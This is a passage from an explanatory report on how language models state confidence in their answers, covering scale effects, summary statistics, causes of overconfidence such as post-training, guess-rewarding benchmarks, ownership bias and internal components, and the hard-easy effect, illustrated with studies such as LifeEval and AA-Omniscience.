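Changing the scale shows how strongly models favour particular numbers. Dai and Wang tried a scale from 60 to 100 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence. On that scale, a score of 90 means 75% confidence, so a model would have to write 96 to express 90%. The scores crowded closer to the top, whereas they would have spread over the new range in the same proportions as before if the models had adjusted. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 7% of the new scale, down from about 12% of the usual one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from about 8% to 3%, which is little more than one point.

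Unusual scales weakened the preference for round numbers but didn't remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of 5, and nearly 9% were clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20, which they recommend. That finding depends on how they marked the answers, so it needs confirmation.

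Replacing numbers with words can also cause problems. Cacioli gave the small models ten verbal classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Top scores almost disappeared for most models, but five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, so the prompt had disrupted their answers. When Ghosh and colleagues used five labels, a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning chose almost only the two most extreme, "certain" and "no idea".

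The question format may affect confidence scores even when the scale stays the same. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models gave one probability for each true-or-false question, but divided 100% among four options for reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Averaged over the 11 models, confidence was 92% and accuracy 82% on the true-or-false questions, while confidence was 82% and accuracy 94% on the reading questions. Having to give each alternative some probability may have lowered confidence in the chosen option. But the two sets also differ in content, and models that divided 100% among options on science questions averaged 91% confidence, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

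A stronger test keeps the questions the same. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models sets of ten questions and asked how many they had answered correctly. In a second version, the models didn't answer the questions and only estimated how many they could get right. On expert-level physics questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error fell from 65% in the first version to 17% in the second, while its accuracy was about the same (24% and 27%), so its confidence must have dropped sharply. GPT-4o's error fell less, from 32% to 21%. Xu and colleagues also found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than as an expert, even though their accuracy was similar.

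Reasoning before answering does not affect confidence the same way on every task. In Michael and colleagues' study, reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence on the age-at-death task and chat models averaged 66.5%, but on the true-or-false questions the averages were 93% and 92%. These figures compare types of model, since both groups were told to reason briefly before answering on these tasks.

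Within a single model, longer reasoning can go with lower confidence. Cacioli found a correlation of −0.41 between reasoning length and stated confidence in 409 answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Question difficulty could explain this, because harder questions need more reasoning and deserve less confidence. Adjusting for difficulty only weakened the correlation to −0.36, but the adjustment relied on how hard the questions were for other models, which is an imperfect guide to how hard they were for this one. The result therefore doesn't show that writing more makes a model less confident.

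### Summaries for bunched scores

Confidence scores rarely spread evenly around a centre, so the mean and standard deviation usually describe them poorly. After Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to express doubt, the model gave 494 answers a confidence of 5% and 498 answers a confidence of 95%. The mean of these scores is about 50%, although none of them is close to that value.

When nearly all scores are high, a few low ones can greatly increase the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, with 90 at 95% confidence, six at 90%, three at 80% and one at 20%. The mean is 93.5% and the standard deviation is 7.9 points, but without the answer at 20%, the standard deviation would be 2.8 points. A score of 90% looks ordinary because it is less than half a standard deviation below the mean, yet only ten of the 100 answers scored 90% or lower.

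A large standard deviation can also come from the software that reads the answers. In the first version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a comparison of 33 models, the program that extracted GPT-oss-120B's scores filled in a value of 50 in 980 cases. The paper reported that this model had the most variable confidence of all, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points, and presented this as a distinct kind of failure because the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A histogram, which shows how many answers have each score, would have revealed a suspicious spike at 50.

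A histogram is therefore the best place to start, with a separate bar for each value the model uses. Wide bars would hide the difference between a model that always states 95% and one that varies between 90% and 99%. Three simpler figures can then summarise the shape:

- **The share at the ceiling** is the percentage of scores at or above a stated cut-off. Studies use different cut-offs, such as 90%, 95% and 100%, so their figures aren't directly comparable.
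- **Percentiles** show how much of the distribution lies below a given score. The 5th percentile is often more informative than the median, since it shows how low a score has to be before it is rare for that model.
- **The number of distinct values** shows how finely the model grades its confidence. It needs to go with the share at the commonest values, because a model may use many values only once or twice.

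Percentiles are less informative when many answers share the same score. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, so its median and 90th percentile are both 100. A lower score can still indicate unusual doubt, but 100 is too common to indicate unusual certainty.

Cacioli proposes rejecting a set of scores before any further analysis if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the scores fall on the same side of 50%. The first condition is a sensible warning, but the second is too strict for capable models. In the satellite study, GPT-6.1 Sol stated at least 70% confidence for 95.7% of its answers, so its scores would be rejected even though they had an AUROC of 0.79. A model that is usually right should usually state confidence above 50%, and variation between 70% and 100% can still be informative.

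### Typical for a model, a prompt and a task

The same score can be high for one model and low for another. In the satellite study, fewer than 2% of Opus 5.5's scores were 0.9 or higher, so a score of 0.89 would be high for that model. It would be among the lowest 11% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores.

Two models from the same developer can differ just as much. Michael and colleagues showed every model the same 1,790 ready-made answers, of which 52% were correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave them an average confidence of 60%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave them 96%. Scores from one version are therefore a poor guide to what is normal for the next.

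The normal range of confidence scores also depends on the scale, the instructions and whether the model answers the question before giving its score. Claude 3 Sonnet had calibration errors of 17% and 65% on the same physics questions under two different prompts, so a confidence level that was normal under one would have been far from normal under the other.

Confidence scores also vary with the kind of task. In the satellite study, every model's stated confidence was lower on questions that required mapping changes from images than on questions that could be answered by calculating from the data. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. GPT-6 Luna's confidence averaged 0.78 on the calculation questions and 0.55 on the mapping questions, so a score of 0.6 from that model would be low for a calculation but slightly above average for a map.

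## Why do models report such high confidence?

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that people or automatic graders score highly.

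Researchers have traced high confidence to post-training, tests that reward guessing, models' bias towards answers presented as their own, and particular components inside the model. These explanations can all be true. But the evidence on post-training comes mainly from token probabilities, and the argument about guessing concerns whether a model answers at all, so neither directly explains why a model writes "95%".

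### Post-training

There is a good reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to be well calibrated. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a base model faces many questions with two options and always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.8, although that option is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

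−0.6 × ln 0.8 − 0.4 × ln 0.2 = 0.78

A probability of 0.6 would instead give a loss of 0.67. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true rate, much as a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true chance. Kalai and colleagues generalise this argument. If a model's higher probabilities are too high or too low overall, multiplying them by a common factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce the loss, so further training could easily improve the model.

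Early measurements agreed with the theory. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made their calibration worse. OpenAI reported the same pattern in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but no longer did after reinforcement learning.

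Those results left one doubt. Researchers had tested post-trained models only in a chat format, so the format itself might have caused the damage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took six open models that exist in both a base and an instruction-tuned version and measured the token probabilities of their answers on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base models and once with the chat template, which divides the text into turns for the user and the assistant. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in each case:

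| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, so tuning caused most of the increase. Calibration got worse even though tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. Its final ECE of 0.42 is about equal to the share of questions it got wrong, as would happen if it put nearly 100% probability on its chosen option every time.

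In each of the three families, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one. The loss may therefore be smaller in frontier models, but outsiders can't check this because developers don't release the base versions.

The comparison also covers post-training only as a whole, so it can't show which step causes the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two possible causes from earlier work. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to training models to match human preferences, which can concentrate probability on one answer and leave less for alternatives that might be correct.

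Post-training is a weaker explanation for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to give a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. Both figures are higher than they would be for answers the models had chosen, since three of every four options were wrong. But because only a quarter of the options were right, underconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.25, so the base models were already overconfident. They had learned how people state percentages from human writing, and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* suggested in 2023 that models may be imitating people when they state their confidence.

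### Grading that rewards guessing

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages that answer.

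Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has an expected score of about 0.003. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

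On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing can greatly improve a model's ranking. For example, two models might each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that responds "I don't know" to the other 400 scores 600. The model that always guesses scores about 700 and ranks higher, although it also gives about 300 false answers.

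A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the test's designers choose. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 points, and 0.9 requires 9. With a penalty of 3, the model that always guesses would score 700 − 900 = −200 in the example above, and the model that abstains when unsure would still score 600.

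Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to include such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Of the ten well-known evaluations they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

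The mathematics is sound, but it is less certain how much of real models' behaviour it explains. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so it is plausible that they train models to guess. But the argument isn't based on an experiment, such as training the same model under both marking schemes. It also doesn't directly cover stated confidence. On a right-or-wrong test, a model that adds "95%" to its guess scores the same as one that adds "20%". A habit of answering every question as if the answer were known could well raise the confidence that models state, but that is an extra assumption.

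### How often current models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer. The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by a firm that compares models independently. The test's "hallucination rate" considers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

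hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The table combines November results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) with October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
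| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the remaining 52%, and about 2% of all its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

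The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Carbon's net score was 54 and Opus 5.5's was 48. Opus 5.5's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. It would have beaten Carbon under right-or-wrong marking, but its extra wrong answers gave it a lower net score.

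A penalty for wrong answers doesn't always favour the cautious model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the leaderboard, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate must therefore be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it answers so many questions correctly that it has few left to guess.

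Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate on an earlier version of the test from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The incentive to guess remains, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by an overall index that gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers 5%.

A hallucination rate summarizes a model's behaviour over thousands of questions, so unlike a confidence score, it doesn't show which answers to doubt. It also counts all wrong answers equally, whether the model was almost guessing at random or strongly favoured the wrong answer. A model can even answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error, as in Kalai and colleagues' counterexample.

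### Ownership bias

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing models the same answer in two places. In one version, the user asks a question, the answer appears in the assistant's turn as if the model had just written it, and the user asks how likely it is to be right. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. They did this for each of the four answer options, so three quarters of the answers attributed to the model were ones it had not chosen.

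They asked for confidence in three ways: through P(True), as a percentage, and with one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. Confidence was higher for the "own" answers in every case. The table shows the average difference in percentage points:

| Questions and models | P(True) | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
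| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics, six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions, six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% more confidence in models' own responses is the average for labels in the first row. Individual models varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points on MMLU, while Qwen3 30B's labels rose by 46 points.

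If sycophancy, the well-known tendency of language models to agree with the user, had dominated here, the models would have reported more confidence in the user's answers, not less. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence for that answer, because it would otherwise have written something else. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment doesn't test it. The prompts also differed in wording, not only in the position of the answer. When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the effect may come from that change.

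One simple way to counter this bias is to copy the model's answer into a new user message, as if someone else had proposed it, and ask for confidence there. This needs no retraining and works through any chat interface. On MMLU, it reduced the six models' average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for labels. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were between 0.077 and 0.113.

The MMLU test makes the fix look better than it is, because most of the answers were wrong and anything that lowers confidence will help. The gains on the free-form questions, where the models had no list of options, are better evidence. They were smaller but still clear, with average reductions in ECE of between 0.063 and 0.181. However, like the 50-point correction to the conjecture forecasts, the new framing could be reducing ECE by lowering confidence, without making the scores better at ranking right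 answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the scores for right and wrong answers and generally saw no clear separation between them.

The fix also leaves many models overconfident. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. With the answers in the assistant's turn, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. With the answers in the user's message, they still ranged from about 135% to 243%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also overconfident about the ready-made answers in Michael and colleagues' study.

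### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on MMLU and two sets of free-form factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model first answered a question and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99.

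Their method has four steps:

1. **Measure the lean towards high numbers.** Just before the model wrote its confidence, the researchers took the average raw score of six high values, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for six low values, from 0 to 30.
2. **Swap the answer.** For each question the model got wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one, left everything else in the conversation unchanged, and measured the lean again.
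3. **Select the clearest cases.** They kept the questions on which the model leaned strongly towards high numbers after its own wrong answer and much less after the correct one.
4. **Trace the difference.** They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change.

The components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process the information at a single position. In both models, the most important ones were in the middle and later layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 527,743 connections between components, and keeping just the 3,000 most important reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections instead eliminated 74% to 79% of the lean towards high numbers across the two models on PopQA and NQOpen.

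At least eight of the ten most important components in each model were the same for PopQA and NQOpen, which suggests that their role is not specific to one set of questions.

The researchers then intervened on the top ten components while the model was producing its confidence score. In one intervention, they replaced each component's output with its average output after correct answers had been swapped in. In the other, called steering, they subtracted from each component's output a fraction of the average difference between its outputs before and after the swap. They calculated these averages from the selected cases but tested the interventions on all the questions.

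On PopQA, steering at half strength reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and replacing the outputs reduced Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.570 to 0.018. The best reductions on MMLU were smaller, at about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. Increasing the steering from half to 0.8 of full strength raised Qwen's ECE on PopQA to 0.170.

Changing the components changed the stated confidence, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the best result, Llama's ECE of 0.018, probably overstates the improvement. The Brier score under that intervention was 0.161, while steering at half strength gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The low ECE may therefore come partly from scores that stay close to the model's overall accuracy, as in Ghosh and colleagues' study, but are little better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

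Zhao and colleagues interpret the components as a default bias towards high confidence, which depends on whether there is an answer but hardly on whether it is correct. That seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B draws on some evaluation of the answer. Both could be right, since a model could evaluate its answer and also have components that raise its stated confidence. The models also differ greatly in size. The largest that Zhao and colleagues tested was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on which they repeated part of their work. Steering cut its ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

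These components could come from post-training, or the base model could already have them from training on human writing. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, and they propose comparing versions of the same model saved at successive stages of training to find out where the components come from.

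## Does confidence fall as tasks get harder?

Confidence falls as tasks get harder, but in most models it falls much less than accuracy does. As a result, models are usually overconfident on hard tasks and, on some tests, underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this combination the hard-easy effect and described it in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models. They also found that part of the effect can come from how researchers measure difficulty.

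### The effect in people

The classic experiments use questions with two options, such as which of two countries has more people. Participants choose one and state their confidence, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people averaged 72.4% confidence on general-knowledge questions and got 63.8% right. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

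Hard questions usually differ from easy ones in other ways, such as topic and wording, so difficulty itself may not cause the change in confidence. Michael and colleagues designed their age-at-death task, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same.

### LifeEval

Each LifeEval question has four steps:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25.
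2. The model guesses the age at which he will die.
3. The model states the probability that this guess is within a certain margin of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a smaller one makes the question harder.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age.

For the last step, they take every age within the margin, multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the results:

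true probability = sum over ages in the range of (chance of reaching the age × chance of dying at that age)

Suppose a woman has reached 90 and the model guesses she will die at 91, with a one-year margin that also counts 90 and 92 as correct. If the chances of dying at those three ages, for someone who reaches each one, were 13%, 15% and 17% (invented figures), the true probability that the guess is correct would be 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.15 + 0.87 × 0.85 × 0.17, or about 39%. A stated confidence of 60% would then be 21 points too high, which a single right or wrong answer on an ordinary test can't show.

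The table shows the average results of the 11 models at the two extremes:

| Margin | Stated confidence | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Between the easiest and the hardest level, the true probability falls by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, so confidence drops by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. A straight line through the two results is

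confidence = 28.8% + 0.56 × accuracy

and it predicts overconfidence when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfidence above that. This line is only an illustration, because it uses two averages from a mixed group of models, and the results for margins of 5 and 10 years need not lie on it.

Averaging the error across difficulty levels hides most of the problem. With equal numbers of questions at each extreme, the average error would be (24.6 − 11.5) / 2, or about +6.6 points, which looks like mild overconfidence. Subtracting 6.6 points from every score would still leave confidence at 27.6% on the hardest questions, far above the true probability of 9.6%. On the easiest questions, it would increase the error by lowering confidence to 73.9%, when the true probability is 92.0%.

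### Reasoning models and chat models

Models also differ widely from these averages. For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grows with difficulty, defined as 1 minus the true probability of the best possible guess. This rate is their hard-easy coefficient. It is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty, since every point of lost accuracy then becomes a point of overconfidence.

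| Model | Type | True probability | Stated confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| o3 | reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
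| GPT-4o | chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |

The coefficient averages 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averages 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But almost all the models guessed ages equally well, and their guesses were close to the best possible average of 56.8%. The chat models had enough information about lifespans to choose a sensible age, but most of them barely adjusted their confidence to the margin. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

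Michael and colleagues classified models as reasoning or chat models by how their developers market them, not by how much they reasoned, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning solves the problem. On a set of logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the best reasoning models with 96.5% correct, although the study counts it as a chat model. The two Claude Sonnet models got only 42% and 45%, which suggests that they weren't reasoning at length. They still had fairly low hard-easy coefficients, so something other than long reasoning must also matter.

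Another possible explanation is that some models had memorised the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each response for specific figures from the tables. This check found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. But memorisation can't explain every good result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only one such response, and its coefficient was 0.177 on the 692 responses with no sign of the tables. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had only 35 to 45 responses with no sign of the tables, too few to show how they would perform without memorised figures.

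### Noisy judgement

Random error in people's stated probabilities could explain the hard-easy effect without any bias towards high confidence. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, modelled a stated probability as a true judgement plus random error. They reanalysed three earlier studies and showed that the same data could produce overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether researchers grouped the answers by stated or actual probability.

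Random error has this effect partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right figure is 100%, any error makes the estimate too low, and if it is 0%, any error makes the estimate too high. Average estimates are therefore too low at the top of the scale and too high at the bottom, while errors in the middle largely cancel out.

A related explanation is that people have limited information about their own performance. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that people overestimate their results on difficult tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. They explain that people's estimates stay too close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student who usually scores 70% finds a new test confusing. The confusion might mean a bad result or might mean little, so 55% is a sensible guess. If the real score is 40%, the student looks overconfident.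 After a test that felt easy, the student might guess 85% and score 95%, which looks underconfident. Both guesses are reasonable given what the student knew.

Michael and colleagues also attribute the effect in language models mainly to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, but add that models may fail to detect that they lack relevant knowledge. Random error alone fits the LifeEval averages poorly. Suppose a model sometimes gave the true probability and otherwise gave a random number averaging 50%. To match the stated confidence, about 61% of its scores would have to be random on the hardest questions, but only about 27% on the easiest.

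The results fit better with the idea that the models' confidence stays too close to a usual level, provided that level is too high for this test. The models' guesses had a true probability of about 53% on average. If confidence stayed too close to that average, the models would switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 53% accuracy, and the errors would cancel out over the whole test. On the illustrative line, the switch comes at 66% instead. Since these models usually state high confidence, they plausibly start from too high a figure and adjust it too little. LifeEval doesn't test this explanation directly, but it would account for both the shallow slope and the average overconfidence.

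### When the effect is a statistical artefact

Some psychologists doubt that the hard-easy effect reveals much about how people judge their knowledge. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that the usual method creates much of the effect. Researchers commonly use the share of right answers to measure how hard a test was, then subtract that same share from confidence to calculate overconfidence. If chance lowers the share, the test therefore looks harder and people look more overconfident. If chance raises it, the reverse happens.

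They give an example with four tests. On each one, people's true accuracy and their average confidence are both 75%, so they are perfectly calibrated and the tests are equally hard. By chance, the measured accuracy differs:

| Test | Confidence | Measured accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 4 | 75% | 70% | +5 points |

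Tests 2 and 4 look hard and seem to show overconfidence, while tests 1 and 3 look easy and seem to show underconfidence. Luck alone has produced a perfect hard-easy effect, with a correlation of −1 between measured accuracy and overconfidence.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how general the problem is. If d is the share of right answers on a test and f is the average confidence, then overconfidence is f − d, and

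covariance(d, f − d) = covariance(d, f) − variance(d)

The hard-easy effect is the tendency for overconfidence to shrink as measured accuracy rises. It appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This condition is easy to meet because chance makes accuracy vary even when every test is equally hard. Merkle concludes that nearly all judges, including those who are perfectly calibrated on every question, will show the effect in realistic experiments, and that its presence therefore can't support one theory of confidence over another.

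Juslin and colleagues corrected for the shared error with a simple method from earlier work, using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. In 17 data sets from their laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every extra point of accuracy before any correction. Splitting the questions alone reduced this slope to 0.42, and correcting for errors at the ends of the scale alone reduced it to 0.41. Both corrections together reduced it to 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27. The remaining effect could therefore be zero, although the corrections rely on assumptions that may be wrong.

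The way questions are chosen also affects how overconfident people appear. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets of questions picked by researchers with 35 of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, probably because people who write quizzes like questions with surprising answers. A difference remained between sets of equal difficulty. Where people got about 65% right, they were overconfident by 10 points on picked questions and by 5 on random ones. Benchmarks for language models can have the same problem, most obviously Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer.

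### How far LifeEval escapes the objection

LifeEval avoids the shared error because both its measure of difficulty and its true probabilities come from life tables, so a lucky run of right answers can't make a question look easier. It also has no trick questions, since each one just combines an age, a sex and a margin. These models' confidence therefore really does fall less than their accuracy as questions get harder.

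Juslin and colleagues warn that on a scale from 0% to 100%, errors near the ends can't be separated from a real bias towards high confidence. On the hardest LifeEval questions, where the true probability averages 9.6%, a model's confidence can be too low by at most about 10 points but too high by as much as about 90. This could account for some of the 24.6 points of overconfidence. But the scale doesn't always produce a large effect, because DeepSeek-R1 used the same scale on the same questions and had a coefficient of only 0.053.

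LifeEval is also unusual because the margin is written in the question, so a model can see how hard the question is. On trivia or mathematics, it has to judge for itself whether it is likely to be right. The source of uncertainty differs too. Nobody can predict an age at death exactly, whereas a model gets a trivia question wrong because it lacks the fact or fails to recall it. A model could therefore handle the uncertainty in LifeEval well and still be unable to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

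### Estimating a score before answering

Xu and colleagues, who had models estimate their scores on sets of ten questions with and without answering them, used exam questions at three levels: high school, college and expert. The table shows GPT-4o's results with the quiz prompt, which asks for answers as well as an estimate, and with the answer-free method, which gets the answers from a separate prompt:

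| Questions | Quiz: accuracy | Quiz: confidence | Answer-free: accuracy | Answer-free: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 95.0% | 97.1% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| High school biology | 94.8% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| High school chemistry | 80.5% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| High school physics | 74.0% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| College physics | 70.0% | 88.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Expert biology | 58.6% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
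| College chemistry | 58.0% | 82.0% | 57.0% | 78.0% |
| Expert physics | 40.6% | 70.6% | 41.1% | 57.8% |
| Expert chemistry | 38.9% | 69.4% | 37.8% | 51.1% |

A straight line fitted to the quiz results has a slope of 0.51, close to the 0.56 from LifeEval. Without answers, the slope is 0.78, so GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely. These slopes rely on accuracy measured from the model's own answers, which can be off by a few points by chance, but errors that small can't explain much of the pattern because accuracy ranges from under 40% to 95%.

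GPT-4o was overconfident in every row, so it didn't show the underconfidence on easy tasks that is part of the hard-easy effect. Smaller models' confidence can be far less sensitive to difficulty. With the quiz prompt, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 87.7% on high school biology and 36.7% on expert physics, but its confidence fell only from 99.4% to 92.8%.

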